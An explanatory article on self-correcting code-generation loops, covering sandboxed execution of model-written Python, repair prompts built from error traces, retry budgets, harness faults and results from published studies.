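# Self-correcting code generation from runtime errors: sandboxed execution, repair prompts, retry budgets and executability rates

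## What a self-correcting code loop does

A self-correcting code loop is software that gives a language model (an AI system that writes text and code on request) another try when its code fails. The loop asks the model for a program and runs it. If the run fails, the loop sends the failure and the original request back to the model and asks for a new version. It stops when a run succeeds or when it reaches a limit. Programmers do much the same by hand when they run a draft, read the error message and edit the code.

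### The steps

The loop starts from a specification, the original statement of what the program must do. The specification may be a sentence of English, a function's name and inputs, a few worked examples, a set of tests, or a mixture of these. The model writes a first program from it.

The loop then runs that program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits time, memory, and access to files and the network. The sandbox is needed because nobody has read the code yet, and it could delete files or run forever. If the run fails, the sandbox returns an error trace, which contains the error type, a message, and the chain of calls that led to the error. The loop combines the specification, the failed program and the error trace into a repair prompt, which the model uses to write its next program. This new attempt is called a repair.

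```
self_correct(specification, tests, max_attempts):
    prompt = specification
    for attempt = 1 to max_attempts:
        program = model(prompt)
        result  = run_in_sandbox(program, tests)
        if result shows no failure:
            return program, "no failure seen", attempt
        prompt = specification + program + result.error_trace
    return program, "attempts used up", result.error_trace
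```

The list of tests may be empty. `max_attempts` includes the first program, so a value of 5 allows four repairs. Setting `max_attempts` is the simplest way to set a retry budget, the limit on further attempts. Builders also set the budget in time, money, or tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and providers bill for.

The loop returns a status with the program because it can end either with no failure seen or with no attempts left. In the second case, the returned program has just failed, and a caller who ignores the status will use it as though it worked. The wording "no failure seen" is deliberately weak, for reasons explained below.

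Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, writes the repair step as $c_i = M(p, c_{i-1}, e_{i-1})$, where $M$ is the model, $p$ the problem, $c_{i-1}$ the previous program and $e_{i-1}$ its error. The model receives only the latest failure, so the first program affects the third only through the second. Papers also count attempts differently. Arimbur allows five programs in all, while Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, allow five repairs after the first program, for a total of six.

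### A first program that crashes

Suppose the specification reads: return the mean of daily sales, leave out missing entries, and raise an error if no valid entry exists. Python usually marks a missing value with the special object `None`. The model's first program, in a file called `sales.py`, ignores that possibility:

```python
def mean_daily_sales(sales):
    return sum(sales) / len(sales)

print(mean_daily_sales([10, None, 20]))
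```

The last line calls the function on three days of sales, the second of them missing. Python's `sum` starts at 0, adds 10, and then tries to add `None` to 10. Python has no rule for that addition, so the program stops and prints an error trace, which Python programmers call a traceback (newer versions also underline the faulty expression):

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "sales.py", line 4, in <module>
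    print(mean_daily_sales([10, None, 20]))
  File "sales.py", line 2, in mean_daily_sales
    return sum(sales) / len(sales)
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'NoneType'
```

The last line of the traceback gives the type of error and a message, and the lowest level of the trace is usually where the error occurred, according to Oxford RSE's teaching page *Errors and Exceptions*. Here that level is line 2. The Python documentation's *Built-in Exceptions* defines a TypeError as the error raised when an operation is applied to an object of an inappropriate type.

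The trace shows the model the line and the offending value, but not how to treat a day with no sales figure. Only the specification covers that. The repair prompt includes the specification again because several edits would make this TypeError go away, and some of them would compute the wrong mean.

### Crashes and assertion failures

The sales program crashed, meaning that the language or a library raised an error and the program stopped. The Python interpreter, which executes the code, can detect a crash without information about the program's purpose. Adding `None` to a number breaks a rule of Python whether the numbers are sales or temperatures.

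Plenty of wrong programs break no rule at all. Adnan and Kuhn give the example of a function that tests for odd numbers when the task asked for even ones. It runs to the end and returns a wrong total. To catch it, somebody has to supply the right answer in advance, and that is what a test does: it pairs an input with the output that the program ought to give. For the sales function one such test would be

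```python
assert mean_daily_sales([10, None, 20]) == 15
```

If the function returns any other number, the `assert` statement raises an AssertionError. In an assertion failure like this, the program runs but its output fails a test. The first sales program instead crashes inside the call, before the comparison. Both kinds of failure reach the loop as a Python error with a trace, so the loop has to check the error's type to treat them differently.

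Crashes and assertion failures also differ in how much their traces help with repair. A crash trace usually points close to the fault, but Adnan and Kuhn note that an assertion failure's trace points to the line of the test, wherever in the program the fault lies. Repair rates reflect this difference. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems, the seven models that Arimbur tried repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of assertion failures. In Adnan and Kuhn's tests of four models, assertion failures made up 79% to 100% of the failures left after five repairs, depending on the benchmark.

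A loop without tests can detect only crashes. With an empty test list, the pseudocode above returns the first program that runs to the end, even if it is wrong, and can report only that it detected no failure. The loop can also reject a correct program. The specification for the sales function requires an error when every entry is missing. If the sandbox runs a correct program on `[None, None]`, the loop will treat the required error as a crash and prompt the model to remove it.

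### Self-Debugging

Earlier researchers trained special-purpose models to repair code from compiler errors or execution results. Prompting a general model to do this goes back to Self-Debugging, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and UC Berkeley introduced in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, first released as a preprint in April 2023. They put a few worked examples of debugging in the prompt for the model to imitate, without any additional training.

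Each turn of Self-Debugging has up to three steps. The model writes a program, explains it, and receives feedback on whether it is correct. The feedback can come from running tests or from the model's own judgement. The process stops when the feedback is positive or after ten turns, though most successful runs finished within three.

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback:

- **Simple feedback** is one sentence that calls the program wrong, with no details.
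- **Unit test feedback** adds the test that failed and the result that the program actually gave.
- **Explanation** has the model describe its code line by line. Programmers know the trick as rubber duck debugging, after the habit of explaining one's code to a toy duck.
- **Trace** has the model write out, step by step, what the program would do on an input. The model imagines these steps, so they differ from a true execution trace, which records the values of variables while a program runs.

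In one of their examples, the model translated into Python a C++ function that counts the zeros at the end of a factorial. C++ drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, but Python's `/` keeps it. As a result, the translated function ran without crashing but returned 1.8 for an input of 9, where the test expected 1. The unit test feedback showed the model this result, and the model replaced `/` with `//`, Python's whole-number division.

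The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks. In TransCoder, the model translates 560 C++ functions into Python, with ten tests per problem, all visible to the model. MBPP has 500 short Python exercises with three tests each. Chen and colleagues showed the model one test and used the other two, kept hidden, to judge the final program. Codex and GPT-4 were OpenAI models of the time.

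| | TransCoder, Codex | TransCoder, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program only | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| One fresh program if the first is wrong | 84.5 | 80.0 | 65.4 | 77.0 |
| Simple feedback | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Unit test feedback | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Unit test and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Unit test and trace | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

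Most of the gain came from running the code. Adding an explanation to the test result gained at most 1.6 points in these columns, and the imagined trace lowered Codex's score on TransCoder by almost four points. When Chen and colleagues removed the test runs and had the models judge their own code, GPT-4 rose from 77.3% to at most 78.4% on TransCoder, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 89.1%. Among the repairs that worked, 62% on TransCoder (with GPT-3.5) and 69% on MBPP (with GPT-4) fixed wrong outputs, which a loop without tests would have missed. The rest fixed runtime errors.

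They also tried the Spider benchmark, which provides no tests and requires the model to turn a question into a database query. One question asked which customers had both an order on the road and an order shipped. The first query looked for single orders with both statuses. No such order can exist, so the query ran without an error and returned an empty table. The model found the contradiction by generating an explanation of the query, then rewrote the query. Overall, Codex improved from 77.5% to 80.8% on Spider, and the other three models gained about one point or less.

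The comparison in the second row of the table is uneven because it sets one extra fresh program against up to ten turns of debugging. Later studies that gave both methods the same number of attempts have sometimes found no advantage for repair.

### Where such loops run now

Researchers still usually test these loops on single functions. Arimbur reran the basic loop on seven models from 2024 and 2025, with a repair prompt that contained only the problem, the last program and its error. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on a cleaned-up version of MBPP. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.6% to 96.3% on HumanEval. These gains depend on good tests, because the same tests sent errors back to the model and decided the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest HumanEval gain, partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the extraction of its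 first program.

Data analysis is a second setting, where results are harder to check because the user usually doesn't know the right answer in advance. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* lets a model write Python in a sandbox and keep rewriting a failing program until it runs. *NeuroAgent* (2026), a system for analysing brain scans, sends the full error trace back to the model until the script succeeds or reaches a retry limit. A separate validator then checks that the output files have the expected names and structure, which catches a missing file header but not a bad analysis in a well-formed file.

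*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) shows how often this happens. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 30 questions, three times each, by writing programs that fetched data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. With one attempt per question, 69 of the 90 programs ran and 46 gave exactly the right answer. Necula then added a loop of up to three attempts, which screened each program before running it, ran it in a separate process with a 45-second limit, and returned cleaned-up error messages that never contained the right answer. With the loop, all 90 programs ran and 69 gave the right answer. The other 21 were silent errors, meaning wrong results from programs that ran without raising an error, most often with the wrong shape or unit. Resending the original request after a failure, with no error message, also produced 69 right answers. Silent errors were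 no less common on broader tasks. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), a data-science agent that repeatedly verified its own work still made 405 silent errors in 1,054 tasks.

The third setting is the coding agent, which works in a whole repository, meaning all the files in a software project. The model itself chooses what to run. It issues tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to read a file, edit one or execute a command, and the output of each call goes into its next prompt. Anthropic describes a Claude Code session that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code and the tests, edits the code, reruns the tests, and reports that all three pass.

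In the pseudocode above, a clean run ends the loop. But an agent's loop normally ends when the model stops making tool calls and writes a closing message, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for its own agent. The model can therefore stop while tests are still failing, or without having run any. Developers can cap turns or spending. If Claude Code hits a cap, it returns an error status and no final answer, so Anthropic tells developers to check the status before reading the result.

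Agents in repositories often have to write their own tests, because the issue they are fixing comes without any. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent which forgets the case of an empty list may leave it out of both the fix and the test, so the fix will pass. They had a second agent write the tests without seeing the fix, and measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports whose official tests stay hidden. Their repair agent resolved 61.2% of the issues without generated tests, 57.3% with tests from a second agent based on the same model, and 65.3% with tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol.

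## Running generated code in a sandbox and classifying the result

The software around the model, called a harness, extracts a program from the model's reply, checks it, runs it in the sandbox, classifies the result and cleans up. Any of these steps can fail even when the model's program is correct. The loop then asks the model to repair correct code, and the failure counts against the model in the final score.

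### Extracting the program from the reply

Arimbur told every model to return only Python code, without explanations or formatting, but still needed a routine to clean the replies. The routine deletes the reasoning that some models write before their answer. It extracts the code from between the code block markers, even if the reply broke off before the closing marker. If the reply holds only the body of a function, the routine restores the function's first line and indents the rest.

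This routine sometimes failed on output from reasoning models. With the thinking mode of Qwen3 32B switched on, long stretches of reasoning ended up in the code and caused syntax errors. Only 75.0% of its first programs passed on HumanEval, against 87.8% with thinking off. Repair then raised the pass rate by 14.0 points with thinking on and 4.9 points with it off, but thinking mode still finished lower, at 89.0% against 92.7%. Part of the thinking-mode gain came from fixing errors the harness had introduced, as was also the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first programs passed only 73.2% of the time.

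Lost spaces can do as much harm, because Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a function. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a comparison of repair and resampling on small models, caught an extractor that stripped leading indentation. Suppose the model answers the request for a daily sales mean with only the body of the function:

```python
    valid = [x for x in sales if x is not None]
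    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

This meets the specification. It skips missing entries, and if no valid entry exists, the division by zero raises the required error. An extractor that trims the spaces at the start of the reply and then adds the function's first line produces this instead:

```python
def mean_daily_sales(sales):
valid = [x for x in sales if x is not None]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
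```

Python stops with an IndentationError, and the repair prompt blames the model for spaces that the harness removed.

Necula avoided most of this by using a provider feature that forces the reply into a fixed format. The model had to return the code, the dataset it used and a short rationale in separate fields. Of 360 runs, 359 got through this stage, and the other failed because of a server error at the provider. Where no such feature exists, the harness should at least store the raw reply so that a corrected extractor can process it without calling the model again.

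The harness should also check why the reply ended. A model that reaches its output token limit stops mid-line, and the truncated program looks like a syntax error. Strong models still reach this limit. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, lists exceeded output limits and refusals as most of the errors remaining in its version 4.0.

### Checking the code before running it

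Python can parse a program without running it, which finds every syntax error in a few milliseconds. The parser should use the same version of Python as the sandbox, since newer versions accept syntax that older ones reject.

Some harnesses add a static checker, which reads the code and rejects it if it contains a forbidden import or call. This can lower the share of programs that run. When the model had one attempt per question, 21 programs failed to run, and Necula's checker had rejected 15 of them for importing `sys`, a standard Python module that programs commonly use to read arguments or exit. Had all 15 run, 93% of programs would have run instead of 77%.

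The remedy for these rejections is to tell the model the rule on imports. When Necula's loop returned error messages, no run ended in a rejection, but two of 90 did when the loop resent the original request without comment. Listing the permitted modules in the specification would also prevent the first failed attempt.

This kind of checker is useful for rejecting code quickly with a clear message, but it can't stop hostile code, because nobody can list every dangerous construct. Necula states that the checker and a separate process are not a general sandbox, and that a production system needs operating-system controls on file and network access.

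### Subprocess, container or virtual machine

The simplest way to run the program is as a subprocess, a separate process that the harness starts on the same machine. According to the documentation of Python's *subprocess* module, its `run` function captures what the program prints and kills the program when a time limit expires. The caller can also pass a fresh set of environment variables, the named settings that a process normally inherits from its parent, to withhold the passwords and access keys that developers often keep there. Necula ran each program without the key that the harness used to call the model.

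Running generated code in a subprocess with a time limit protects the harness from crashes and endless loops, but from little else. The program has the same permissions as the user who started the harness, so it can read that user's files and use the network. Reaching the time limit kills the program, but any processes it started may keep running.

*SideKernel* (2026) sorts stronger sandboxing methods by where they draw the boundary. A container gives the program its own files and view of the machine, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that handles requests for files, memory and network. A language runtime, such as those for WebAssembly, lets code use only what the runtime offers. A virtual machine has its own kernel.

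The main weakness of containers is that they share the host's kernel. Filters can limit the system calls (requests to the kernel) that a program may make, but gVisor's documentation describes the program as still "only one system call away from host compromise". Running the program as an ordinary user isn't a complete safeguard either. *Sandboxing*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its evaluation framework Inspect, warns that a capable model may gain administrator rights inside the container.

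A virtual machine doesn't share the host's kernel, but it has to boot its own and reserve memory for it. Stripped-down versions called microVMs reduce this overhead. The commercial service E2B starts one in under 200 milliseconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). gVisor is a middle option between sharing the host's kernel and running a virtual machine. It puts a second kernel, written from scratch in Go, between the program and the host, so an attacker has to break both. It doesn't stop attacks that exploit the processor itself, and programs that need a kernel feature gVisor lacks will fail.

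For short programs, starting the sandbox can take longer than everything else. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are too heavy for a 50-millisecond Python run, and instead confines an ordinary process using Linux features that need no administrator rights.

Coding agents differ in whether and how they sandbox the code they run. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that in July 2026 Gemini CLI supported several sandboxes, including Docker containers and gVisor. Claude Code had one that the user could switch on. OpenCode had none and relied on rules about which commands to permit.

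A restricted container is a sensible default for a loop that runs short functions from a known benchmark. A separate kernel is worth its cost when the specification or the files come from outsiders, who may have planted instructions for the model, or when the machine holds data that matters. The step from one to the other can be small. This command runs one attempt in a Docker container:

```
docker run --rm --name attempt-3 --network none \
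  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 256 \
  -v "$PWD/attempt-3:/work:ro" -w /work \
  python:3.12-bookworm@sha256:DIGEST \
  timeout 30 python program.py
```

On a machine with gVisor installed, adding `--runtime=runsc` runs the same container on gVisor's kernel. The `:ro` lets the program read its folder but not write to it. UK AISI warns that code that can write to a folder on the host might edit the sandbox's configuration file and give later runs more privileges.

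### Limits, network access and a clean start

Time limits vary with the work. Arimbur allowed 15 seconds for each test case. NVIDIA's example settings for HumanEval give a program 30 seconds, 256 megabytes of memory, one processor and no network. Necula allowed 45 seconds, which had to include a download from Eurostat. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent eight hours per task. Its maintainers chose that figure by first running the tasks with generous limits, then picking limits that left the scores unchanged. The same method works at a small scale by timing a known correct program on a busy machine and setting the limit several times higher.

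The sandbox needs an explicit memory limit because a Docker container has none by default. Docker's *Resource constraints* explains that when a Linux machine runs out of memory, the kernel starts killing processes to free some, and it may kill something other than the program at fault. The command above sets `--memory` and `--memory-swap` to the same value, which also prevents the program from swapping to disk.

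A resource limit that is too tight causes failures of its own. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same model and tasks. Under the strictest setting, which killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The rate fell to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no cap.

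Scores barely changed between the strictest setting and three times the allowance, since most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times the allowance, more memory changed what the test measured. For example, some models began one statistical task by installing a large set of data-science libraries, and the installation succeeded under generous limits but ran out of memory under tight ones. Without a cap, the score was six points higher than under the strictest setting. Anthropic advises setting a guaranteed memory allocation for each task and a higher limit at which the system kills the container.

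Network access is best left off unless the task needs it. A program without a network can't send files away, fetch malware or look up a benchmark's answers. Necula's tasks needed network access, so the harness allowed connections to only one address, Eurostat's. Eurostat could have revised a figure during the experiment, so Necula compared the live data with a saved copy for all 30 tasks and found no differences.

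Developers can also switch the network on by accident. Inspect's generated Docker configuration blocks network access, but a custom file replaces that whole configuration, even if the developer only wanted to set a memory limit. Docker then allows outbound connections by default, so UK AISI tells developers to repeat in any custom file the line that turns the network off. Settings also don't carry over between sandbox providers, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, advises checking each provider's isolation before relying on it.

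Without a network the program can't install packages, so the container's image (the stored files it starts from) must already include them. The versions should be fixed, because a label such as `python:3.12-bookworm` can point to a different image next month, while the digest after the `@` in the command identifies one exact image. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 tasks for version 2.1, and pass rates rose most where failures had come from changes in the environment over time, unsuitable resource limits or unclear instructions.

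Fixed environments for whole repositories need ongoing maintenance. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Run or Not to Run* that running a project's tests means keeping a tested image for every repository and every release. In one arm of their experiment, they deliberately left out the dependencies, and the agents' attempts to run tests failed and gave no useful feedback.

Each attempt should also begin in a fresh container. Otherwise a program that crashes halfway may leave behind a partly written file that makes the next program fail, or pass when it should have failed. Coding agents are an exception during a session because they build on their own earlier edits, but their finished change should be applied and tested in a clean container, as the official SWE-bench harness does.

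### Reading the result

After the run, the harness has the program's ordinary output, its error output and its exit status, a number returned when the program ends. A status of 0 usually means success, and an uncaught Python error gives 1. With the command above, 124 means that the program overran its 30 seconds, 137 usually means that the kernel killed it for using too much memory, and 125 means that Docker itself failed before the program began.

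A killed program leaves no traceback, because Python stops before it can write one. If the harness passes on the empty error stream, the model gets no information about the failure. The harness has to write the message itself, for example that the program exceeded 512 megabytes of memory.

Exit status 0 can also be misleading. If the harness appends its tests to the program's file, a program that calls `exit()` early ends with status 0 before any test has run. The harness can detect this by printing a random string after the last test and checking for it in the output.

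Inspect keeps at most 10 megabytes of output by default and drops the beginning of anything longer without raising an error. That suits a traceback, which has the error type at the end, but it ruins a long structured result. UK AISI advises writing such results to a file and reading them from there.

The table lists the outcomes in the order in which a harness can check for them.

| Outcome | How the harness recognises it | Does it belong in a repair prompt? |
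|---|---|---|
| No code found | The reply contains no program, or breaks off | Yes, with the required reply format, once the extractor and token limit are in order |
| Rejected before running | The static checker finds a forbidden import or call | Yes, naming the rule |
| Syntax error | Python can't parse the program | Yes, unless the extractor damaged the code |
| Sandbox failure | The container didn't start or didn't answer | No; run the same program again |
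| Missing dependency | Python raises a ModuleNotFoundError | Yes, if the package was never on offer; no, if the image should contain it |
| Timeout | The program overran its own time limit | Yes, stating the limit |
| Crash | Any other uncaught error, or the system killed the program | Yes, unless the specification requires the error or the environment caused it |
| Malformed output | The program ran, but its output has the wrong format | Yes, with the required format |
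| Wrong output | A test fails | Yes for a visible test, never for a hidden one |
| Correct | Every test passes | No; the loop ends |

A loop without tests can't reach the last two rows.

### Faults that the model can't repair

An environment fault is a problem that should be fixed outside the program, such as a package missing from the image or a container that never started. Sending it to the model is harmful because the model will change something, and it may delete a correct import or rewrite a working calculation to get around the problem.

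Inspect reports to the model a documented set of expected errors, such as a timeout or a lack of permission to read a file. When an unexpected error occurs, such as a lost connection to a remote container, Inspect marks the run as an error and does not pass the error to the model.

A timeout can come from the program or from the sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, a guide for people who connect new kinds of sandbox to Inspect, separates a program that passed its deadline from a sandbox that did not respond. For Docker this takes two timers, one inside the container and one on the host that expires later. The guide's sample code scores an overrun as a wrong answer and raises an error if the sandbox did not respond. The harness may retry an unresponsive sandbox at most twice, but should not if a second run could repeat a side effect, such as adding a row to a database.

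Missing packages are just as ambiguous. The import may name a real package that the builder forgot to install, or one that the model made up. Installing whatever the program imports is dangerous because attackers can publish malware under names that models tend to invent, a risk that *SideKernel* lists for coding agents. A list of available packages in the specification resolves the ambiguity. If the missing package is on the list, the builder must fix the image. Otherwise, the model must do without it.

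When the cause of a failure is unclear, the harness can run a known-correct program in the same environment. If that fails too, the fault lies outside the model's code, and the loop should stop and alert its operator. Neither this check nor a rerun in a new container should count as one of the model's attempts.

Wrong output has a similar problem, because the test itself may be at fault. Necula's first run of the benchmark asked for a JSON object (a standard text format) with six named fields, but the prompt left out two rules that the scoring code enforced. Rankings had to label each country with the key `code`, but programs wrote `geo`. Units had to be in words, but programs gave Eurostat's official abbreviations. The scorer therefore marked correct answers as wrong, and the loop reached only 53.3%. After Necula added both rules to the prompt, the same loop reached 76.7%. Rescoring the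 old answers with a rule that accepted any key gave 74.4%, so most of the improvement came from correct answers that the scorer had rejected.

The unstated rules also changed a conclusion. The loop was not significantly better than a single attempt under the first version, but it was under the second. Such faults are common in published benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repository work, are broken.

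### Faults that distort a comparison

Verma found three more faults besides the lost indentation and corrected them before they affected a result. The harness had written scored records for a model that was not available. Such a score looks like any other in a table, so a harness should refuse to score a run in which the model never replied, and should count failed calls separately from failed programs.

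The next fault was a token limit that cut off replies under one method but not another. As a result, the gap in pass rates reflected which method's replies fitted the limit. Repair prompts tend to produce longer answers, especially when they ask the model to explain its mistake first, so a limit that suits one method can be too low for another. After the correction, Verma checked that no reply in any arm had reached the limit.

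The last fault came from the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt produces exactly the same program. Resampling then doesn't help, however many attempts are allowed, which makes repair look better by comparison. Verma kept temperature zero for the first program and raised it to 0.8 for every retry under every method.

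Repair at temperature zero can stall in the same way. Because Arimbur's repair prompt includes only the latest failure, a model that returns its failed program unchanged gets an identical prompt next time, and the remaining attempts will probably produce the same program. Hosted models vary a little even at temperature zero. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, passed between 81.1% and 84.1% of problems on its first try in three runs with the same prompt. A harness can detect a stall by comparing each new program with the earlier ones before running it.

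### Clearing up

In the Docker command above, `--rm` deletes the container when the program ends. If the harness times out first, killing the `docker` command on the host can leave the container running. The command therefore names the container so that the harness can remove it. Inspect has a separate command to clean up after an interrupted evaluation, and NVIDIA's harness stops stray containers when it exits.

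Leftover containers also affect later results by taking processor time from new programs, which then exceed limits they would otherwise have met. By default, Inspect runs at most two Docker sandboxes per processor at once, and UK AISI warns that overloading the machine leads to failed evaluations.

Before deleting anything, the harness should save the raw reply, the extracted program, the exit status, both output streams and the image digest. A builder who later finds a fault in the extractor or scorer can then correct the results without calling the model again, as Necula did when rescoring the first experiment.

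## Building the repair prompt from the error trace

When a failure comes from the model's own program, the harness turns it into a prompt for the next attempt. The prompt has four parts: the specification, the current program, the error trace and an instruction. For the first sales program, which crashed on a missing entry, it could read:

```
SPECIFICATION
Write a Python function mean_daily_sales(sales). Return the mean of daily
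sales, leave out missing entries, and raise an error if no valid entry exists.
```

CURRENT PROGRAM (sales.py)
def mean_daily_sales(sales):
    return sum(sales) / len(sales)

print(mean_daily_sales([10, None, 20]))

ERROR TRACE
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "sales.py", line 4, in <module>
    print(mean_daily_sales([10, None, 20]))
  File "sales.py", line 2, in mean_daily_sales
    return sum(sales) / len(sales)
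TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'NoneType'

INSTRUCTION
The program failed with the error above. Work out what the error shows, what
caused it, and which change removes the cause. The new program must meet the
whole specification. End with the complete program in one Python code block.
```

The repair prompt starts with the specification in its original wording, partly to guard against repairs that change what the program does. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 3,914 faulty Python programs. Removing the docstring, the text that describes what a function should do, was one of the two prompt changes that lowered repair success most.

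The program in the repair prompt has to be the exact text that the sandbox ran, or the line numbers in the trace won't match it. If the harness put imports or tests above the program, it should include those lines in the prompt or renumber the trace. The prompt usually needs only one program. PyCapsule, described in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, 2025), keeps only the latest failed program in the prompt because models use information less reliably as prompts grow.

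The repair prompt includes an instruction to return a complete program so that the harness can extract and run the reply exactly as it did the first one. If the model returns only the changed lines, the harness has to merge them into the old code, and that extra step can fail.

### Trimming the error trace

Extra material in the prompt can do harm. Dai and colleagues gave the models six kinds of feedback on the same faulty programs:

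| Feedback in the repair prompt | Programs repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| Test results, static analysis, a fixed sentence and an expert review together | 63.6 |
| Expert review, written by a model that had seen the correct solution | 62.9 |
| Test results | 57.9 |
| A fixed sentence calling the code wrong | 53.1 |
| Static analysis | 49.2 |
| Review written by a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8 |

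The static analyser, pylint, reports style violations alongside possible bugs, and its output helped less than a sentence with no details. The two best kinds of feedback required a correct solution, which a loop in real use doesn't have. Test results are therefore the best feedback available to such a loop, and they beat the sentence with no details by only 4.8 points.

The six-line trace from the sales program needs no trimming. Traces grow long when the program calls into libraries, when the harness wraps the program in code of its own, or when a function calls itself without end. Three parts of a trace are worth keeping in every case:

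- the last line, with the error type and message;
- the deepest frame (one level in the chain of calls) that lies in the model's own program, with its line of code;
- the call or test that started the chain, because it usually shows the input.

The repair prompt can usually omit stack frames from installed libraries, since the model can't edit that code. It can also omit the harness's own frames and everything the harness prints after the error.

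*SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) scores each line of a tool's output and drops the low-scoring lines. In one example, a coding agent reran a test script for a program that generates JSON schemas, and the script crashed with `TypeError: unhashable type: 'list'`. That error message, the final line of the traceback, scored highest of the 21 lines. The method also kept the traceback's header, the outer calls and the expression that failed. It dropped a frame that only passed the call along to the failing line, and the footer with the working directory and exit code.

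Endless recursion produces the longest traces. Python stops a function after about 1,000 nested calls and shortens runs of identical frames, but two functions that keep calling each other still fill the trace with alternating frames. PyCapsule's error handler shortens such traces because they can exceed the model's input limit. It also names the error type and filters out irrelevant lines.

When agents run a whole project's tests, the relevant lines are harder to find because the output mixes tracebacks with logs and file listings. *Squeez* (2026) treats trimming this output as a small task for a separate model. In its example, the model receives 501 lines of output and a request to find the traceback that explains an ImportError, and it returns the line numbers of the few relevant lines. The harness can then copy those lines from the original, which avoids the risk that a summary garbles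 a file name or a value.

When an assertion fails, Python prints the source line of the test, which normally contains the expected answer. If the test is hidden, the harness must remove that line to protect the evaluation. In Adnan and Kuhn's loop, the only feedback to the model was that a hidden test had failed.

### Showing the failing input

A visible test poses the opposite problem, because Python's own report of an assertion failure leaves out the most useful fact. Suppose the model had written a program that skips missing entries in the sum but still divides by the number of all days:

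```python
def mean_daily_sales(sales):
    total = 0
    for x in sales:
        if x is None:
            continue
        total += x
    return total / len(sales)

assert mean_daily_sales([10, None, 20]) == 15
```

The program ends with this trace:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "sales.py", line 9, in <module>
    assert mean_daily_sales([10, None, 20]) == 15
AssertionError
```

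The trace contains the input and the expected output but not the 10.0 that the function returned. The harness can supply it by storing the result before comparing it:

```python
result = mean_daily_sales([10, None, 20])
assert result == 15, f"input [10, None, 20]: expected 15, got {result}"
```

Some test scripts end by printing only pass or fail. For a Java version of FeedbackEval, *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) describes converting such scripts into test classes for JUnit, a Java testing library, so that the repair prompt could include the output of each failed check.

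Three short values cost almost nothing to include, but some failing inputs run to megabytes. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, collected 200 wrong C++ programs from the contest site AtCoder, with a median failing input of over 1 MB. They asked four models for ten repairs of each program and counted the programs that at least one repair fixed:

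| Model | No failing input (%) | Original failing input (%) | Reduced failing input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-4 9B | 8.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Including the original input in the repair prompt never helped, and DeepSeek-V3 repaired seven fewer programs with it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to language models' known tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

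In one study, a model wrote a short script for each task to shorten the failing input. The script deletes a chunk of the input and runs the faulty program and a correct one on what remains. If the two outputs still differ, the script keeps the deletion. If they agree, it restores the chunk and tries smaller ones. In one case, the script cut a file of more than 3 MB to three lines, and Qwen2.5-Coder, which had failed with the whole file in its prompt, then found the missing loop. The scripts shortened the input for 95% of the programs. A model that tried to write a shorter failing input directly succeeded for only 40%.

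The gains for the two stronger models are small, between one and four programs out of 200. The method also needs a correct program to compare against, which a repair loop does not yet have. Crashes are easier to handle because the script only has to check that the shorter input still raises the same error.

Yang and colleagues also tried showing only the output lines that differed, without the input. With Qwen2.5-Coder this fixed 20.0% of the programs, the same as showing no test. If the input is too long even after reduction, their harness keeps the first and last lines up to a set number, never splits a line, and marks the gap with an ellipsis. It shortens only the text in the prompt and still runs the tests on the complete file.

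### Why some errors are easier to repair

An undefined name is among the easiest errors to repair because the message contains the missing name and the fix is often one line, such as an import. On HumanEval, Arimbur's models repaired 77% of undefined names, about 66% of syntax errors and 45% of assertion failures. Some of the unrepaired syntax errors came from unfinished functions or broken indentation that no single edit would fix. On MBPP, where the problems are shorter, the rate for assertion failures rose to about 63%, probably because there is less code that could contain the mistake.

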